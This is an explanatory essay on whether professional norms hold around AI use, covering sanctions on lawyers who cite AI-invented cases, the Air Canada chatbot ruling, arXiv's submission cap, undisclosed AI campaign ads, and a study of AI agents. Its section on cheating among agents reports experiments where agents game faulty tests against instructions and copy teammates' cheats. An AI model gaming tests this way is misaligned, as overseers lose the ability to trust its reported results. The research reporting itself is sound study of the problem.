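In American federal courts, the duty to verify comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. As Rodriguez explains in *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026), courts have judged that inquiry by an objective standard since 1983, so the profession didn't need a new rule when lawyers began using chatbots.

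In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Willison (2025), a software developer, suspected at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the mistake, but now calls that naive.

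Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions worldwide where a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The first count below comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and the October count comes from *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle missing legal authority.

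| Date | Known cases |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Most of these cases reveal little about lawyers' norms, because people representing themselves filed the material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts their share at about 60%. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee provisionally puts it at 64% of the entries in his collection, with lawyers at 18% and the rest mixed or unclear (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). People who represent themselves don't risk losing a licence or disappointing colleagues, and they may not know that chatbots invent cases.

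The figures for lawyers alone also rose steeply. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which draws on Charlotin's database, counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026.

The worldwide quarterly total has recently started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Later additions may make this decline smaller. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures suggest that only about 700 of them date from that period. The rest were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and he will probably find more from the autumn.

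### Did the sanctions work?

Courts have raised the penalties. In the federal cases Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts about $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it in March. Later that year a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

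Rodriguez argues that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and some individuals do seem hard to deter. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. But a rising count doesn't show that sanctions had no effect, because it depends on three things:

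known cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing a fabrication × share of those that courts expose

The monthly number of cases in which courts exposed AI fabrications in American lawyers' filings rose about 2.25-fold between 2025 and 2026. This could mean that lawyers became more careful or less careful. If AI-assisted filings doubled and courts became one and a half times as likely to expose a fabrication, cases would have tripled had lawyers been no more careful, so the share of AI-assisted filings with a fabrication must have fallen by a quarter. If AI-assisted filings rose by only half and the likelihood of exposure stayed the same, that share must have risen by half.

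AI use is growing. Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody seems to have measured how the chance of exposure has changed.

Researchers can avoid the problem of exposure by examining filings directly, as Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park did with millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports no spike in invalid citations. About 6% were defective every year, including the years before generative AI.

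That result is less reassuring than it looks, because a thousand invented cases among a million citations would raise the defective share only from 6.0% to about 6.1%. Sobel and colleagues also stress that an AI's inventions are hard to tell from human error at that scale. Their data end before 2026, which accounts for more than half of the known cases. But the 6% shows that the old norm was looser than some judges' indignation suggests. Lawyers and courts had long tolerated citations with small mistakes, because a reader could usually find the right case anyway.

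Charlotin credits the recent decline mostly to better AI tools, which would make it a technical success rather than a success for professional norms. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model on 92 legal drafting tasks, and its results cast some doubt on this explanation. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The tests included no models released after late 2025, so later models could still have caused the decline.

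Fines may also be too small to deter lawyers, given the chance of getting caught. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and courts catch half of those. A $5,000 fine then costs a lawyer who never checks an average of $250 per brief, less than the $300 check. Checking would become the cheaper option if the fine doubled, or if software cut the check to five minutes, worth $25. The example probably understates the deterrent, because most lawyers also care about their reputations and a suspension costs far more than $5,000.

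A court could find out whether tougher penalties work by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each month, before and after it announces the penalties. It would help if similar courts nearby kept their old penalties for comparison.

### The cheap check and the expensive one

To verify a citation, a lawyer has to check that the case exists and that it supports her argument. She can do the first by searching a database, which Free Law Project, a nonprofit, lets anyone do for free. The second takes much more work because she has to read the case.

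Software is now good at detecting citations to cases that don't exist. In tests described in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an AI agent built on GPT-5 caught every one, but it did less well on altered quotations and misstated holdings. The overall scores that Liu and colleagues report imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer using it would still have to check a lot by hand.

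Mistakes may be shifting towards kinds that a quick check misses. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the mistakes are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). No count yet shows how large the shift is.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that its precautions included a policy on AI and training for over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500, but the firm itself escaped a penalty.

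The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has tried to make the more laborious check, reading the cited cases, the standard. When it suspended two immigration lawyers over invented cases and quotations, it wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. It criticised the lawyers most harshly for trying to pass the errors off as typos. The judge in *Mata* likewise punished both the original mistake and the cover-up. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) argues that courts should go further in separating honest mistakes from recklessness, since fabricated citations typically do little substantive harm. This resembles a just culture, and it might encourage lawyers to correct their own errors sooner. But even when the mistake is honest, the opposing party still has to pay for the time spent searching for cases that don't exist.

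New rules mostly restate the existing duty. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a proposal by the State Bar of California to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and a Texas proposal to have anyone who signs a filing represent that its citations are not fabricated. Signing may remind people of the duty at a useful moment, but it is unlikely to persuade a lawyer that her colleagues check their citations if she has seen them skip the check.

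### Who answers for a chatbot?

Lawyers are responsible for what an AI tool writes because they sign it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied a similar idea to messages that nobody signs when it held the airline responsible for its chatbot's advice. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this.

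The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$800 in total. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The duty to verify therefore fell on the airline, which could correct the chatbot for everyone. Blanchard and colleagues see the same principle in the lawyers' cases, where courts treat false citations as a lawyer's professional failure to check them and do not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

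The decision is weak evidence of a general norm because it came from a small-claims tribunal and other courts don't have to follow it. Few customers would sue over the price of a flight, so an airline could pay every such claim and still spend less than it would on fixing the chatbot.

### A limit, a label and an admission

In October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. In October, submissions rose 4%, to a then-record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

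This doesn't necessarily mean scientists broke the rule, because arXiv can refuse a third paper in a month. A limit on each submitter affects only people who would have posted more than two, and co-authors can take turns submitting. October is often busy too, and the total might have been higher without the limit. The limit may well have stopped some people from flooding the site, but it can't create a norm against thin papers, since a scientist can post two of them a month and still comply.

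Political campaigns have a weaker rule and less reason to follow it. A campaign that labels its AI videos risks looking like the only one using AI if its opponent doesn't do the same. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI for the 2026 US midterm elections. Fortune reported that more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI. Many of these campaigns may have had no legal duty to disclose it, because the law varies by state, and some had used AI only to replace stock footage. The true share is probably higher, because researchers can find videos that disclose AI use more easily than those that hide it well.

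Employees face a similar problem. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on how admitting to using AI at work affects trust. People lost trust by disclosing it in a range of settings, such as when a professor used AI to grade or a designer used it to produce work for a client. Trust still fell when they used softer wording, such as adding that a person had reviewed the result. It fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

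If a designer who uses AI would lose twice as much trust by being exposed as by admitting it, she does better on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above one half. Schilke and Reimann measured trust, not how many people disclose, but the loss of trust helps explain why a workplace policy that relies on voluntary disclosure may not work well. Clients may also be wrong to trust her less, since a designer who checks AI output carefully may do better work than one who uses none. If more people disclosed, clients might come to see it as normal, but the first to disclose would bear most of the loss of trust.

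### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents now read and build on one another's work, so bad practice can spread among them too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test, and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

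| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, in nearly every case rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Rejecting cheats reduced copying, but far less than a manager might expect. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. In other experiments, where an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected, most agents copied it. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

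Warnings worked well if they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

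Vaid compares these results with research on human norms, in which people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval. The effect of the labels fits that explanation, because the code was the same and only the signal of approval changed. But an agent can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that honest code always fails. That would explain why so many agents copied cheats marked as rejected in the record, even if norms played no part.

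The results also depend heavily on the model. About four-fifths of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may change with the task. The habit of cheating also did not always last. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, close to the 32% rate for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat.

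No people took part, so the study can't show how often a person would copy an agent's shortcut, or an agent would copy a person's. Experiments on people suggest that they may also be more likely to break a rule when they see that others have broken one. In a Dutch study by Keizer and colleagues (2008), 33% of cyclists dropped a flyer in a clean alley, and 69% did so when there was graffiti beside a sign forbidding graffiti. But an employee who sees a colleague cheat may fear dismissal or report it. She will also remember it next month, whereas an organisation can clear an agent's records so that it starts again without them.

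For a team of people and agents, the study is a better guide to managing the shared record than to managing the people. If an employee approves an agent's faulty work because it passed the tests, other agents may treat that approval as permission. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. Both steps are easy enough for a deployer to try before anyone knows why the agents copy.

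### When do norms hold?

Norms seem more likely to hold when breaches are visible, someone can punish them, and compliance is easy, though the cases fit this pattern only loosely.

| Rule | Can others see a breach? | Can anybody punish it? | Is compliance cheap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers cite only cases that exist | Yes, if they look | Yes | Increasingly | Known breaches rose sharply, and the worldwide total has recently fallen |
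| Lawyers describe cases accurately | Only by reading them | Yes | No | Courts report a shift towards this kind of error |
| Scientists post at most two papers a month | Yes | Yes, by refusing the paper | Usually | Probably followed, but submissions rose |
| Campaigns disclose AI in videos | Often not | In some states | No, if rivals stay silent | Over 70% of known videos did not disclose |
| Agents don't write code to fit a faulty test | Yes | The record can only reject the work | No, because honest code fails | Depends on the model and on what the record accepts |

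The first row fits the pattern least well. Lawyers can lose their licences, a court can expose an invented case in minutes, and a free database makes checking easy, yet the number of known breaches grew for three years. The conditions may need time to work, since free checking tools and heavy penalties are recent. Lawyers may also have believed the tools were reliable and so not realised they were breaking a rule.

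These five cases were chosen because somebody had measured them, so they can't establish a pattern. The conditions also tend to occur together. Campaigns, for instance, are unlikely to be exposed, face weak penalties and lose a lot by being honest, so nobody can tell which condition matters most. A large law firm could separate the effects of two conditions by giving a random half of its offices an automatic citation checker, then auditing briefs in a random half of the offices with the checker and a random half of those without it. If the checker alone cut errors as much as the audits did, the burden of complying would matter more than the fear of being caught.

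The effect of a breach also depends on who sees it. A judge can punish a lawyer for citing a fabricated case, but junior lawyers who see such a citation go unpunished learn that their seniors don't check. A partner who finds an invented case in a brief that juniors use as a template should correct the template and tell the juniors why, as well as speak to the author.
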